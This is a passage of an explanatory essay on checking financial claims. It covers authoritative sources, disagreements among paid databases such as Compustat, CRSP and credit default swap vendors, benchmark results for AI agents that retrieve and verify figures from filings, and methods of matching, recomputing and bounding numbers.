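The same method scored 0.958, the highest of all, when the researchers supplied each site's accuracy and identified which sites were copies. That score is somewhat optimistic because they measured the sites' accuracy with the same reference answers they used to grade the method. Someone checking figures on the open web also seldom has this information. Of 20 apparent mistakes by the best method that worked without it, four were only more precise versions of the right answer. Knowing the sites' accuracy would have fixed seven of the others, and knowing the copies would have fixed two more. The other seven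 would have remained, and in three of them more than half of the sites gave the wrong value.

Measuring a site's accuracy requires the authoritative record for at least a sample of its figures. EDGAR provides this record free for company accounts. A checker could compare a site with the filings of a hundred companies and might learn that its figures for total assets are reliable but those for accounts payable are not. There is no such free record for analyst forecasts, so five websites that all give Kesterfield's consensus as $0.60 may have obtained the figure independently or taken it from a single source.

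## What licensed data settles and where paid databases disagree

A checker with a subscription can look up Kesterfield's analyst consensus instead of counting the websites that repeat it. But one compiler's database might give $0.60 and another's $0.64, even though both are expensive and professionally maintained. Kesterfield's $0.63 would then beat one consensus and miss the other. A subscription brings the checker closer to the original figure, but the checker still has to know which database to check the claim against.

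### What makes a source authoritative

A source can be authoritative because it originated the figure, because the parties to a contract agreed to accept it, or because it is right more often than other sources. For a closing price, the exchange is authoritative for all three reasons. Its auction sets the price, fund managers usually promise investors that they will value shares at the official close, and a vendor's copy can be no more accurate than the original.

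The authoritative level of a stock index may not be the most accurate one. The index provider chooses the member companies, calculates the level from their share prices, and publishes it. If the provider uses an outdated share count, it might publish 5,000.00 when its own rules give 5,000.40. An outsider who redoes the calculation with the correct count has the more accurate number, but index funds and futures contracts use the published one. "The index closed at 5,000.00" is therefore true unless the provider issues a correction.

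Each compiler calculates its own analyst consensus, so there is no single original figure. If a company's contract pays managers a bonus when earnings beat FactSet's consensus, FactSet's figure decides the bonus, but a journalist could still use Bloomberg's. The consensus closest to Kesterfield's eventual profit was the best forecast, but not necessarily the best record of what analysts expected. A compiler may also change its records, so its consensus for a past date can differ depending on when someone looks it up. *Rewriting CRSP's History* (Schwarz, Walter and Weiss, 2026) cites earlier research that found later changes to past data in I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts.

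Credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt, are the hardest case. The buyer pays a yearly premium, which dealers quote in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the insured amount, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. Banks and funds trade swaps privately, so no exchange publishes a closing price. *Are All Credit Default Swap Databases Equal?* (Mayordomo, Peña and Schwartz, 2022) compared five databases of swap prices for 89 large European and American companies from 2004 to 2010. For the insurer American International Group (AIG), the average price over the same dates was 902 basis points in the Fenics database and 828 in the CMA database, a difference of $74,000 a year on $10 million of insured debt.

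The databases collect different evidence. GFI, a broker, records the trades that pass through it. Fenics, which GFI also produces, fills in days without a trade using quotes or, if there are none, an estimate from a mathematical model. CMA, Markit and Reuters combine quotes from 30 or more market participants, and each has its own rules for weighting or discarding quotes.

Trades could show which quotes were right, but they were rare. For the American companies during the financial crisis, GFI had a trade on only 2.5% of the days when the other four databases all had quotes. The databases typically disagreed by about 7% of the price on days without a trade, compared with 3.5% on days with one. CMA's quotes tended to move first, but that gave CMA no official standing. AIG was an extreme case, since overall the average gap between databases exceeded five basis points only 14% of the time.

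These examples suggest that if one body originates a figure, its record settles claims about that figure, but if several bodies publish their own versions, a claim has to include the name of the source. A checker with CMA's database can support "CMA quoted AIG at 828 basis points", but can't settle "AIG's swaps cost 828 basis points", because Fenics gives 902. A contract determines only what its parties owe each other. A source with a good accuracy record is a better substitute when the checker can't reach the original.

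### What access adds to an AI system

AI systems can now query some of these databases directly. Bloomberg adopted the Model Context Protocol for its September 2026 launch, and the same standard connects AI systems to Daloopa, which extracts figures from the reports of more than 4,000 public companies. The AI developer Anthropic also advertises "expanded connectors", links to outside data and software, on *Claude financial services*, its product page for banks, insurers and asset managers.

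Daloopa's connection has three functions, which convert a company's name or ticker into an internal identifier, list the figures available for that company, and return values for chosen periods. To check Kesterfield's earnings, an AI system would look up the company, search its list for "earnings per share" and request the third-quarter value.

Kim and Huang (2026), who both work for Daloopa, measured in *FinRetrieval* how much access to Daloopa's database helps AI agents find financial figures. They asked agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 500 questions, each about a single company figure. The agents had either web search alone or web search and the database. Some runs also used a reasoning mode, which lets a model work on a question for longer.

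| Condition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 23.0% | Not tested | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Web search, reasoning mode | 19.8% | Not tested | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| With database | 88.0% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| With database, reasoning mode | 90.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

The 71-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 overstates the database's value. Claude's search tool returned only short extracts from pages. On 55% of the questions, Claude kept searching until it ran out of time or declined to answer, sometimes with the correct figure already in an extract. The agents from OpenAI and Google could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. In reasoning mode, the database raised their accuracy by 18 and 21 points, which is a better estimate of its value.

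Even this estimate probably favours Daloopa, because the questions and the answer key came from the same database that the agents searched. The database always contained the answer, and an agent that found a figure on the web under a different definition would be marked wrong. Kim and Huang limited this problem by using only figures they could trace to a specific cell in a company document. They also reviewed the answers marked wrong in the runs with the database and corrected 13 grading errors, but they didn't estimate how often the grader, GPT-5.2, had marked a wrong answer correct.

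Every answer in the test came from a filing, an earnings release or an investor presentation. The test therefore shows the value of having public figures organised in one place. It has no questions about share prices or the analyst consensus, where a licence can provide data missing from the public record.

Most of the errors agents still made with the database came from misreading it. Kim and Huang traced the 46 errors made by the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 in reasoning mode. In 29, the agent had the wrong period, and in nine it had chosen a similar but wrong figure, such as gross production instead of net. Daloopa names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". Agents requested "2023FY" instead and got the figure for the following year. Accuracy was 65% on the 17 questions about companies whose fiscal years end in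 March, compared with about 96% for those with December year-ends.

Forecasts caused a similar problem because Daloopa files them under the period in which the company announced them. In March 2021 the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the next quarter. Agents that looked under the forecast quarter found $60 million, from a later announcement. A verifier that made this mistake would reject a true claim on the basis of a genuine licensed figure.

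#### Current prices and longer investigations

*FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 635 questions, including some on market data. Some questions ask for a current price and others for a single past figure. The hardest require a longer investigation, such as finding the month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 rose most (April 2020, by 12.68%).

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on two websites. DeepSeek's own site offered ordinary web search, while Tencent's YuanBao added a financial plug-in with direct access to prices and company accounts. On current data, the model scored 37.3% on DeepSeek's site and 69.2% on YuanBao. On single past figures, it scored 35.2% and 40.3%, and on the longer investigations it scored about 14% on both sites. The sites may also have used different search engines, so the plug-in may not explain the whole difference.

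Access to data was only part of the difficulty. Some AI systems had a plug-in but didn't use it, and others mistook an opening price for a closing price. Finance professionals with search tools answered all the questions about current data correctly, far more than DeepSeek-R1 did with a plug-in.

The comparison probably understates what current models can do with web search alone. Hu and colleagues ran their tests in August 2025. By September 2026, newer models without licensed data answered about three quarters of the questions in LiveSearch, which also covers current prices.

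#### The work of a junior analyst

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests models on the work that banks give to junior analysts. In version 2, models could search SEC filings and the web, read and query the pages they found, look up past share prices and use a calculator, but they had no licensed database of company accounts or forecasts. Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.4% when Vals AI retired that version in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led its successor, version 2.1, with 69.5% in late November, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026).

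The results by task suggest where licensed data would help. On version 2, the best models scored 84.8% on analyzing earnings and 81.8% on extracting and calculating reported figures. The best score was 49.8% on comparing the prices that buyers had paid in past takeovers, and 34.5% on building financial models. A licensed database of takeovers would probably raise the takeover score. It would do less for financial modeling, which requires choosing assumptions and carrying numbers correctly through many steps.

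The scores also give partial credit. An answer gets nothing if it misses an essential fact, but it can miss minor details and still score well. The best model got every part of its answer right on only slightly more than half the questions.

### Where paid databases disagree

Compustat, which S&P Global owns, supplies the company accounts behind hundreds of academic studies. Researchers compared 30 of its items with the 10-K filings of about 5,000 companies for the year to September 2012 and found significant differences. How large they were depended on the item and on the company's industry and size.

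Differences between data sources can reverse a conclusion. The 2021 draft of *Lost in Standardization* compared Compustat with the XBRL data in companies' own filings, using 19,615 company-years from 2012 to 2018. It focused on accruals, the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash. If Kesterfield ships a pump in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to December's profit as an accrual. Earlier research had found that shares of companies with low accruals later outperformed those of companies with high accruals.

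The researchers sorted companies into fifths by their accruals, once with data from the filings and once with Compustat's data. The two sources put about 32% of the company-years in different fifths. Buying the lowest fifth and betting against the highest earned 0.67% a month with the filing data, but 0.30% with Compustat's, too little to distinguish from chance. An investor with only Compustat would have concluded that the pattern had disappeared.

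The published version of *Lost in Standardization* found that the choice of data affected six of the 21 such patterns it examined, and that FactSet's figures often differed from the filings by more than Compustat's did. In the earlier draft, however, FactSet's accruals seemed closer to the filings than Compustat's, so neither vendor is clearly the safer choice for every item.

In Smeal Magazine's *New format leads to enhanced interpretability and consistency of financial data*, the researchers say that more than 90% of vendors' data items contain discrepancies. This probably means that more than 90% of item types, such as inventory or tax, have discrepancies for at least some companies. The earlier comparison by Boritz and No found that fewer than 10% of the individual figures in Compustat did not match the filing.

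Totals are more reliable than their parts, as on free websites. The draft found no significant difference in total assets. The gaps in accruals were largest for small or fast-growing companies and for those whose cash flow statements had the most detailed items. Compustat's staff have to fit these items into a smaller set of standard ones, following a manual that S&P Global doesn't publish.

#### The case for standardizing

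S&P Global argues, with good reason, that standardizing "removes reporting variability" and lets customers compare companies across industries and over time. Suppose Kesterfield has revenue of $4 billion and a cost of sales of $2.4 billion, which includes $200 million of depreciation on its factories. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, is 40%. A rival with identical finances reports depreciation on a separate line, so its gross margin is 45%. A database that removes depreciation from both companies' cost of sales would correctly show that they are equally profitable.

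But Kesterfield never reported the adjusted figure, so a verifier that relies on the database will wrongly refute the claim "Kesterfield reported a gross margin of 40%".

Even professional databases have no agreed standard for some measures, which is why Hu and colleagues left adjusted share prices out of their test. Market capitalization is also ambiguous when a company's shares are listed in two places. If a company has 300 million shares in Shanghai at $10 and 100 million in Hong Kong at $8, adding the values of the two listings gives $3.8 billion, but multiplying all 400 million shares by the Shanghai price gives $4 billion.

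#### A new rule for old returns

A vendor can also change a figure by changing its method. CRSP, a share price database, last released data in its old format in January 2025. The new format calculates monthly returns differently. Schwarz and colleagues found that 9.62% of all monthly returns changed by at least one basis point, and that those returns changed by 22 basis points on average.

Almost all of the changes came from the treatment of dividends. The old method assumed that an owner reinvested a dividend at the end of the month, and the new one assumes reinvestment on the ex-dividend date. For example, a share might start the month at $100, close at $100 on the day it goes ex-dividend with a $1 dividend, and end the month at $105. The old return is

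(105 + 1) ÷ 100 − 1 = 6.00%.

The new method multiplies the growth up to the ex-dividend date by the growth after it:

(101 ÷ 100) × (105 ÷ 100) − 1 = 6.05%.

The extra 0.05% comes from the 5% that the reinvested dollar earned in the rest of the month. The difference grows with the size of the dividend and of the price move after the ex-dividend date. Each return is correct under its own assumption, but a checker who compares them to two decimal places could mistake the difference for an error.

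A few changes were much larger. When a share had just listed or had not traded at the end of the previous month, the two methods differed by 7 percentage points on average. The old method could start from a price several months old.

These changes rarely affected a conclusion, unlike the differences in accruals. Schwarz and colleagues recalculated thousands of versions of the return patterns that finance researchers study. The average pattern changed by about a third of a basis point a month, and only about 0.5% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, because the individual differences mostly cancelled out over several decades. Either version is therefore fairly safe for claims about long-run averages, but anyone making a claim about one share in one month has to specify the version.

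#### When to prefer the filing

A verifier should prefer the filing for any claim about what a company reported, including most statements about its revenue, profit or debts. It should also prefer the filing for recent results. The draft of *Lost in Standardization* cites earlier research that found Compustat typically took 15 weekdays to add a new filing.

Standardized figures can be better evidence than reported ones for comparisons between companies. Both companies' figures should then come from the same database, and the verdict should name it. Kesterfield's filing gives a gross margin of 40%, so a claim that the margin is 45% stays unresolved if it doesn't say whether the figure is reported or standardized.

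### Verdicts that outsiders cannot repeat

Suppose a bank's checker looks up the consensus in a paid database and refutes the claim that analysts expected $0.60. Readers without a subscription have to trust the verdict, and the bank's contract may bar it from showing them the figure. The bank could still publish the database's name, the exact query and the time of the lookup so that another subscriber could repeat the check.

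Even another subscriber may get a different answer if the vendor has since changed the record. Mayordomo and colleagues cite a report that Bloomberg often revised its swap prices weeks later. The version of the data matters as much as its name, but people rarely record which version they used. About a third of the articles in five leading finance journals over 25 years used CRSP returns, and Schwarz and colleagues found none that specified whether the data came in the old or the new format.

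The draft of *Lost in Standardization* says researchers typically can't reconcile certain Compustat figures with the original accounts because the procedures that produced them are too complex. For those figures, a subscriber can prove what Compustat reports but can't show how it follows from the company's filing.

The owner of a database can make more of it public. Daloopa released the questions and answers in FinRetrieval, along with a record of every query the agents made, so anyone can inspect those 500 cases. Daloopa also links its figures to the documents they came from, so a checker could use the database to find the right table in a 10-K and then cite the public 10-K. This works for Kesterfield's earnings but not for its consensus, which has no public source document to cite.

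## What public records can prove or rule out

A checker without a subscription still has company filings, press releases and, for most shares, each trading day's high, low and close. There are three ways to use these records. *Matching* means finding the claimed number in a filing. *Recomputing* means deriving it from other numbers the company filed. *Bounding* means working out the highest and lowest values it could have when no free record gives it exactly. For example, a checker can match Kesterfield's earnings of $0.63 a share, recompute its fourth-quarter profit from the annual and nine-month totals, and bound its market value at an unstated time on Tuesday.

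### Matching a filed number

A number can appear in the right filing and still be the wrong answer. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this "right number, wrong account". It tested three AI agents on 540 questions about SEC filings. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256 shares. That number is in a filing, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

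The agents rarely copied digits wrongly. Between 95% and 99% of the claims that Zhu and colleagues scored had the same digits as the cited source, but only 85% to 95% described the number correctly. Of the claims that failed any check, 67.5% to 81.8% were "wrong account" errors, a category that also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 gave Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million, as its total current debt, which was $4,955 million. It also read JPMorgan's table of executives' deferred pay as if it were in thousands of dollars rather than dollars, and reported $542 as $0.54 million.

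Questions about group holdings like Point72's made up only 11% of the total but led to 44% of these errors. On ordinary financial statements, 0.7% to 5.4% of the agents' claims had the right number in the wrong account. The best current models can therefore match a headline figure fairly safely.

Small models are much less safe, even when they have to show their evidence. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The test, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions on 90 recent filings, and its answer key comes from the companies' XBRL tags. For each question, each model was given three pages and had to return the number, the page and a word-for-word quote containing the number. A program then checked that the page was one of the three, that the quote was on it and that the number was in the quote.

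Depending on the model and the setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check. When the models answered once, without extra reasoning, 57% of these errors had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line. For example, one question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. The model quoted the correct line, "(1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", but chose −2,874 instead of 3,145.

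Telling a model which check it had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. It clearly increased that number for four models, because a model can pass the check by finding any line that contains its wrong figure. Extra reasoning reduced these errors in all five ranked models that offered it, although one became less accurate overall, partly because it often ran out of space before finishing. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker would also make the model quote the column heading and the statement of units.

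#### When a mismatch is not a contradiction

A filing can refute a claim only if both describe the same thing. If a writer says that Kesterfield earned $0.63 a share in the third quarter and the filing gives $1.80 for the first nine months, both figures can be correct. The checker in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it and has the same company, period, definition and accounting basis.

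In one study, researchers had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos from official company documents, then checked the memos' 77,272 claims against the same documents. The documents fully supported 37% to 47% of each system's claims, partly supported another 27% to 42%, refuted 1.2% to 1.8%, and left 5% to 11% unresolved. The rest were opinions and other statements that filings can't prove or disprove. Because the memos averaged around fifty claims each, 37% to 41% of them still contained at least one refuted claim.

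The researchers excluded market prices and analysts' reports, so an ordinary research note would probably leave more unresolved. The refuted verdicts seem reliable, since people who reviewed 200 of them agreed with 188. The supported ones are harder to judge, because the paper has placeholders such as "[X1]" where the results of that review should be.

### Recomputing Apple's operating expenses

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that recomputes figures from filings. One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Apple's annual report prints the total, so a checker could just match it, but the test hides that figure and leaves the line items that add up to it.

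VeriFin finds the relevant passages in Apple's filing, and a language model drafts an answer. The rest of the system treats this answer as unproven. A language model also proposes a plan for checking the answer, which specifies the figure the question asks for, the period, the unit, the inputs and the formula. Fixed rules then test the plan against the filing.

VeriFin looks for an XBRL entry that matches each input's concept, fiscal year and unit. It generally uses the value from that entry, even if the language model copied a different one from the text. Apple filed $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative expenses.

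The formula needs an authority of its own, because a program can carry out the wrong formula perfectly. Suppose a model counts the cost of goods sold, $220,960 million, as an operating expense. It gets $283,111 million, and anyone who reruns its calculation will get the same. VeriFin therefore disregards the drafted answer when it chooses a formula. It uses one only if the question states it, the company's XBRL files declare it, a list of standard definitions includes it or the filing's text defines it. Here the total is the sum of the two expenses:

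34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars.

The other lines of Apple's report confirm this, since gross profit of $195,201 million less operating income of $133,050 million is also $62,151 million.

VeriFin then passes the inputs, the formula and the drafted answer to Z3, a program that checks whether mathematical conditions can all be true at once. The answer may differ from the computed total by up to half a unit of the last digit the filing reports, which is $0.5 million here. VeriFin accepts $62,151 million but would reject $57,467 million, Apple's total for fiscal 2024. If Apple had not tagged one of the expenses for fiscal 2025, or no source supplied a complete formula, VeriFin would abstain. The three outcomes correspond to supported, refuted and unresolved.

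VeriFin's tolerance is slightly too strict for sums. Under XBRL International's rounding rule, each of Apple's two expenses could be up to $0.5 million higher or lower than printed, so the exact total could be from $62,150 million to $62,152 million. If the exact total were $62,151.6 million, Apple would be correct to print $62,152 million, but VeriFin would reject that figure.

#### How often VeriFin was right

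Hall and colleagues built 600 questions of this kind from the annual reports of 28 US companies. VeriFin accepted none of 92 wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, while the four methods they compared it with accepted between 6 and all 92. VeriFin abstained on 1.2% of the questions, and 92.2% of its verdicts on the rest were correct.

The next table shows the results for a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, whose answers contained more errors for the checkers to find. The "AI judge" is a language model that reads the evidence and gives a verdict. VerifierFC generates ten lines of reasoning and picks the one that a trained model scores highest.

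| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts, when it gave one | Questions with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 87 | 51.8% | 100% |
| FINDVER's method | 34 | 76.5% | 100% |
| VerifierFC | 27 | 69.8% | 28.7% |
| VeriFin | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |

A checker could avoid all false accepts by rejecting everything, so the number of correct answers it accepts matters too. VeriFin accepted 304 of Qwen's correct answers, compared with 166 for the AI judge, and also made fewer false accepts.

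VeriFin's rejections are much less trustworthy than its acceptances. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly. VeriFin rejected its three wrong answers but also 37 of its correct ones, so more than 90% of the rejections were mistaken. Accepting every answer would have been right 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for VeriFin. Some mistaken rejections came from the planning step. In one case, VeriFin did the arithmetic correctly but compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with the facts for fiscal 2026.

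The 600 questions also suit VeriFin unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the totals that companies declare in XBRL, which are among the formulas VeriFin relies on. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an older test about company filings, VeriFin abstained on 19% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 30% of GPT-5.5's. It again accepted no wrong answers, but it accepted only 34 of GPT-5.5's answers, and the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.7% to 100%.

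In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran their own checker on the Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that Hall and colleagues had released. It gave verdicts on 596 of the 600 questions, wrongly accepting one answer and wrongly rejecting 17. VeriFin had wrongly rejected 46 of the same model's answers, which suggests an improvement, though Guan and colleagues did not run the two systems side by side.

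VeriFin was also tested on two sets of questions where the only evidence was a passage and a table, with no XBRL facts. On one, 89.0% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 83.9% of all answers. On the other, the figures were 92.1% and 90.9%. Most of the benefit of such checkers seems to come from the filed facts. VeriFin cannot verify a stock's closing price or an analyst's forecast, since companies file neither.

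### When the parts don't add up

When a recomputed total differs from the printed one, the checker may just be missing a line. Martin checked the totals that companies declare in XBRL and found that most of those that didn't add up lacked a number for at least one component. XBRL US, which publishes automated checks for filings, likewise warns that many such inconsistencies are not real errors.

Breakdowns are even weaker evidence. Companies never state in a filing that a line's figures by product or division must add up to the line's total. If the revenues of Kesterfield's pump and valve divisions add up to the company's total, that helps to confirm the total. If they add up to less, the company may have other revenue that it does not show separately. Martin concludes that a breakdown can confirm a number but cannot disprove it. The parts may also not match the total if a line was restated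 and the figures come from reports for different years.

Language models often flag consistent financial statements as wrong. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) asked models whether the numbers in simplified financial statements from 43 large US companies were consistent. The main test had 43 clean sets of statements and 62 in which Panda had changed one number. Of 14 complete model runs, nine flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements as wrong, and seven of those flagged every one.

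GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 41 clean sets, but its arithmetic was correct in 39 of them, so a calculator would not have prevented those errors. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the set because the statement gave current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was in assets that the simplified statement left out, such as prepaid expenses.

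The instructions may be partly responsible. They gave every model a checklist with simplified rules for adding up subtotals, which could lead a model to treat an omitted line as an error. Panda wrote another version that warns against this but did not compare the models on it, so the results only show how they behave with one checklist.

Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes on the main test, partly because the test's format made the errors easier to spot. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the changed numbers to match the others, the share of errors that Claude caught fell from 100% to 79%, though it still raised no false alarms. A checker that relies on odd-looking decimals would be little help in finding real misprints, which normally have the same format as the numbers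 around them.

A conventional program showed the same trade-off as the models. When it checked 15 relationships that always hold in the clean statements, such as assets equaling liabilities plus equity, it raised no false alarms across the full collection but caught only 52.8% of the errors. When it checked 30 relationships, including some that depend on lines the statements omit, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. VeriFin's requirement of a complete, documented formula is a reasonable way to avoid such false alarms, although it leads to some abstentions.

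### Public research from start to finish

In most of these tests, the checker already had the right document. In *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), models had to find their own. Its 123 questions, written by finance professionals, require searching the web, choosing suitable sources and often doing a calculation. For one question, the model has to work out Meta's US and Canadian advertising revenue in 2025 as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. It has to find four quarterly figures in Meta's disclosures, add them to get $85.278 billion, and divide by the US total of $117.70 billion in an industry report to get 72.45%.

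The researchers split the questions into 701 separate requirements, such as using the right source or extracting the right number. Claude Opus 5 met the most, 87.59%. GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement on the most questions, 88 of 123 (71.54%). All 15 models did worse at calculating and presenting the answer than at finding the information.

Wang and colleagues could separate the answer from the evidence in most questions. The models gave 1,150 correct answers to these questions, but 201 of those answers (17.48%) lacked some of the required evidence. Missing evidence is a serious fault in a claim verifier even when the number is right, because a reader cannot confirm the verdict.

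These scores don't measure how often public records are sufficient. Wang and colleagues revised or excluded questions that were difficult mainly because the evidence was inaccessible, and every source named in a question is public. They excluded more than nine in ten candidate questions, counting all reasons for exclusion. A model that scored 100% on FinFIRST would be excellent at researching public sources but might still be unable to check Kesterfield's analyst consensus.

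### Bounding a number that nobody publishes

Suppose a company has 200 million shares, and they traded between $48 and $52 on a certain day. A writer gives the company's market value "that day" without saying when. At the close, the checker could simply multiply the share count by the closing price. For an unknown moment during the trading session, the records give only limits:

200 million × $48 = $9.6 billion

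200 million × $52 = $10.4 billion.

Public records rule out a claim of $12 billion, because no price that day would produce it. A claim of $10.1 billion is possible but unproven, because it depends on the writer having used a price near $50.50 rather than the day's low.

Bounds can also support a claim if its wording is loose enough. "About $10 billion", rounded to the nearest billion, covers everything from $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion. The company's value stayed within that range all day, so the claim is true whichever moment the writer meant. The checker therefore has to compare two ranges, the values the records allow and the values the wording covers. If the first range lies entirely inside the second, the records support the claim. If the ranges don't overlap, the records refute it. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved.

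A checker can use the same method to verify a ratio. Suppose Kesterfield traded between $47.60 and $48.90 on Tuesday. Its earnings of $2.41 a share are the sum of four quarterly figures, and if each was rounded to the nearest cent, the exact sum could be anywhere from $2.39 to $2.43. The lowest possible price-to-earnings ratio is $47.60 ÷ $2.43 = 19.59, and the highest is $48.90 ÷ $2.39 = 20.46. Every ratio in that range rounds to 20, so the checker can support the claim that Kesterfield traded at 20 times trailing basic earnings on Tuesday without knowing which price the writer used.

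#### An outdated share count

The share count is usually older than the price. A company gives a recent count on the cover of each 10-Q and 10-K, but it may then issue shares to employees or buy some back before the next report. If the 200 million is three months old and the true count could be up to 5% higher or lower, the limits become

190 million × $48 = $9.12 billion

210 million × $52 = $10.92 billion.

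The range is now $1.8 billion wide instead of $0.8 billion, and two of the verdicts change.

| Claimed market value | Count is exactly 200 million | Count is between 190 and 210 million |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | Refuted | Refuted |
| $10.6 billion | Refuted | Unresolved |
| $10.1 billion | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| About $10 billion | Supported | Unresolved |

The 5% is an assumption and could be too low. Even at the day's highest price, a market value of $12 billion requires almost 231 million shares, about 15% more than the last filed count. A company that had issued that many new shares, perhaps to pay for an acquisition, would normally have announced it, so the checker can search EDGAR for an announcement before rejecting the claim.

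The assumption fails when a stock splits, because the price and the share count must both be pre-split or both post-split. After AIM ImmunoTech merged every 100 shares into one, anyone who multiplied the old share count by the new price would have overstated its market value a hundredfold. Old prices can cause the opposite error, because many websites adjust them for later splits. If the company with 200 million shares later splits them two for one, those websites will show that day's range as $24 to $26. Multiplying that by the original 200 million shares gives $4.8 billion to $5.2 billion, so the checker would reject a correct claim of $10 billion.

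The day's range has limits too, because published highs and lows generally cover only the regular trading session. If the company announced good results at 4:05 p.m. and its shares rose to $60 that evening, a report that night valuing the company at $12 billion would have been correct. The bound therefore refutes a claim only if the claim refers to regular trading hours.

#### Possible and proved

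A program such as Z3 can handle bounds, but an answer consistent with them may still be wrong. In the Apple example, every input had one value, so there was only one possible total, and an answer consistent with the facts had to be correct to within the tolerance. If the price can be anything from $48 to $52, many market values are consistent with the facts. VeriFin accepts any consistent answer, so it would accept $10.1 billion, $9.7 billion and $10.3 billion for the same moment, although at most one can be right. To support a claim from a range, the program has to show that no permitted combination of price and share count would make the claim false.

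A company's half-year accounts can limit what its revenue was in a single quarter, but not its profit. If Kesterfield reports half-year revenue of $2.0 billion, a claim that it took in $2.3 billion in the first quarter is almost certainly wrong, because quarterly revenue is very rarely negative. Quarterly profit is negative whenever a company makes a loss, so a half-year profit of $300 million is compatible with a first-quarter profit of $350 million if the company lost $50 million in the second quarter.

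Public records usually can't confirm an analyst consensus because they lack the full list of forecasts behind it. That list would rule out many claimed figures, since an average can't be higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest. News reports may quote a few forecasts, but the compiler of the consensus may have included others or dropped some of the quoted ones as too old. If the quoted forecasts run from $0.57 to $0.62, the consensus could still be $0.64.

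## What follows when no deciding evidence is found

If a checker searches the open web for Kesterfield's analyst consensus and finds nothing, they have learned very little about whether it was $0.60. The next step depends on why the search found nothing. Many verifiers use one label, such as "not enough information", for all four common reasons.

### Four reasons for finding nothing

| Situation | Example | What to do |
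|---|---|---|
| The record is closed | "Analysts expected Kesterfield to earn $0.60 a share." The averages are in paid databases. | Name the record and pass the claim to a subscriber |
| The record isn't public yet | "Kesterfield earned $2.45 a share in 2026", checked on January 20, 2027 | Save the claim and check it again after the results, or by March 1, when the 10-K is due |
| The search failed | "Kesterfield earned $0.63 a share in the third quarter." The search returned only second-quarter pages. | Open the company's list of filings on EDGAR and find the 10-Q |
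| The claim is too vague | "Kesterfield's profit is up 8%", with no earlier period for comparison | Ask the writer, or calculate the change from both the previous quarter and a year earlier |

What a checker can do next depends on why the evidence is missing. More searching won't help if the figure is in a paid database or the company hasn't finished its accounts, and a subscription won't help if the claim doesn't make clear which period it covers. The checker can usually find the reason by asking whether the claim's wording determines a single figure, which record would settle it, and whether that record is public and free. If the claim is precise and a free, public record would settle it, the search probably missed that record.

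The checker may also have found the evidence and not used it. In one test in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model on 293 general claims, with small collections of evidence chosen to make searching easy. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model declined to decide on 15 and gave a verdict on 18, but an automatic rule overturned those verdicts. For example, the model reasoned correctly that the claim that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

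Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the system had to search the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages, and more elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss. Developers need to know what evidence a verifier had when it gave up, because a better search engine would fix only some of these errors.

A web page that doesn't open is also ambiguous, because a timeout calls for another attempt, while a login page may mean that the record is closed. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), a test of AI systems that search the web, labels an answer "unverifiable" only if every page it cites fails to load for a reason such as a timeout or a block on automated visitors. It counts an answer with a missing or invented citation as incorrect.

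### "If it were true, we would have found it"

People often treat an empty search as evidence that a claim is false. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If the claim is true, a record of it exists.
2. If a record exists, it is somewhere the checker can search.
3. If it is there, the search will find it.
4. The search found no record.

Therefore the claim is false.

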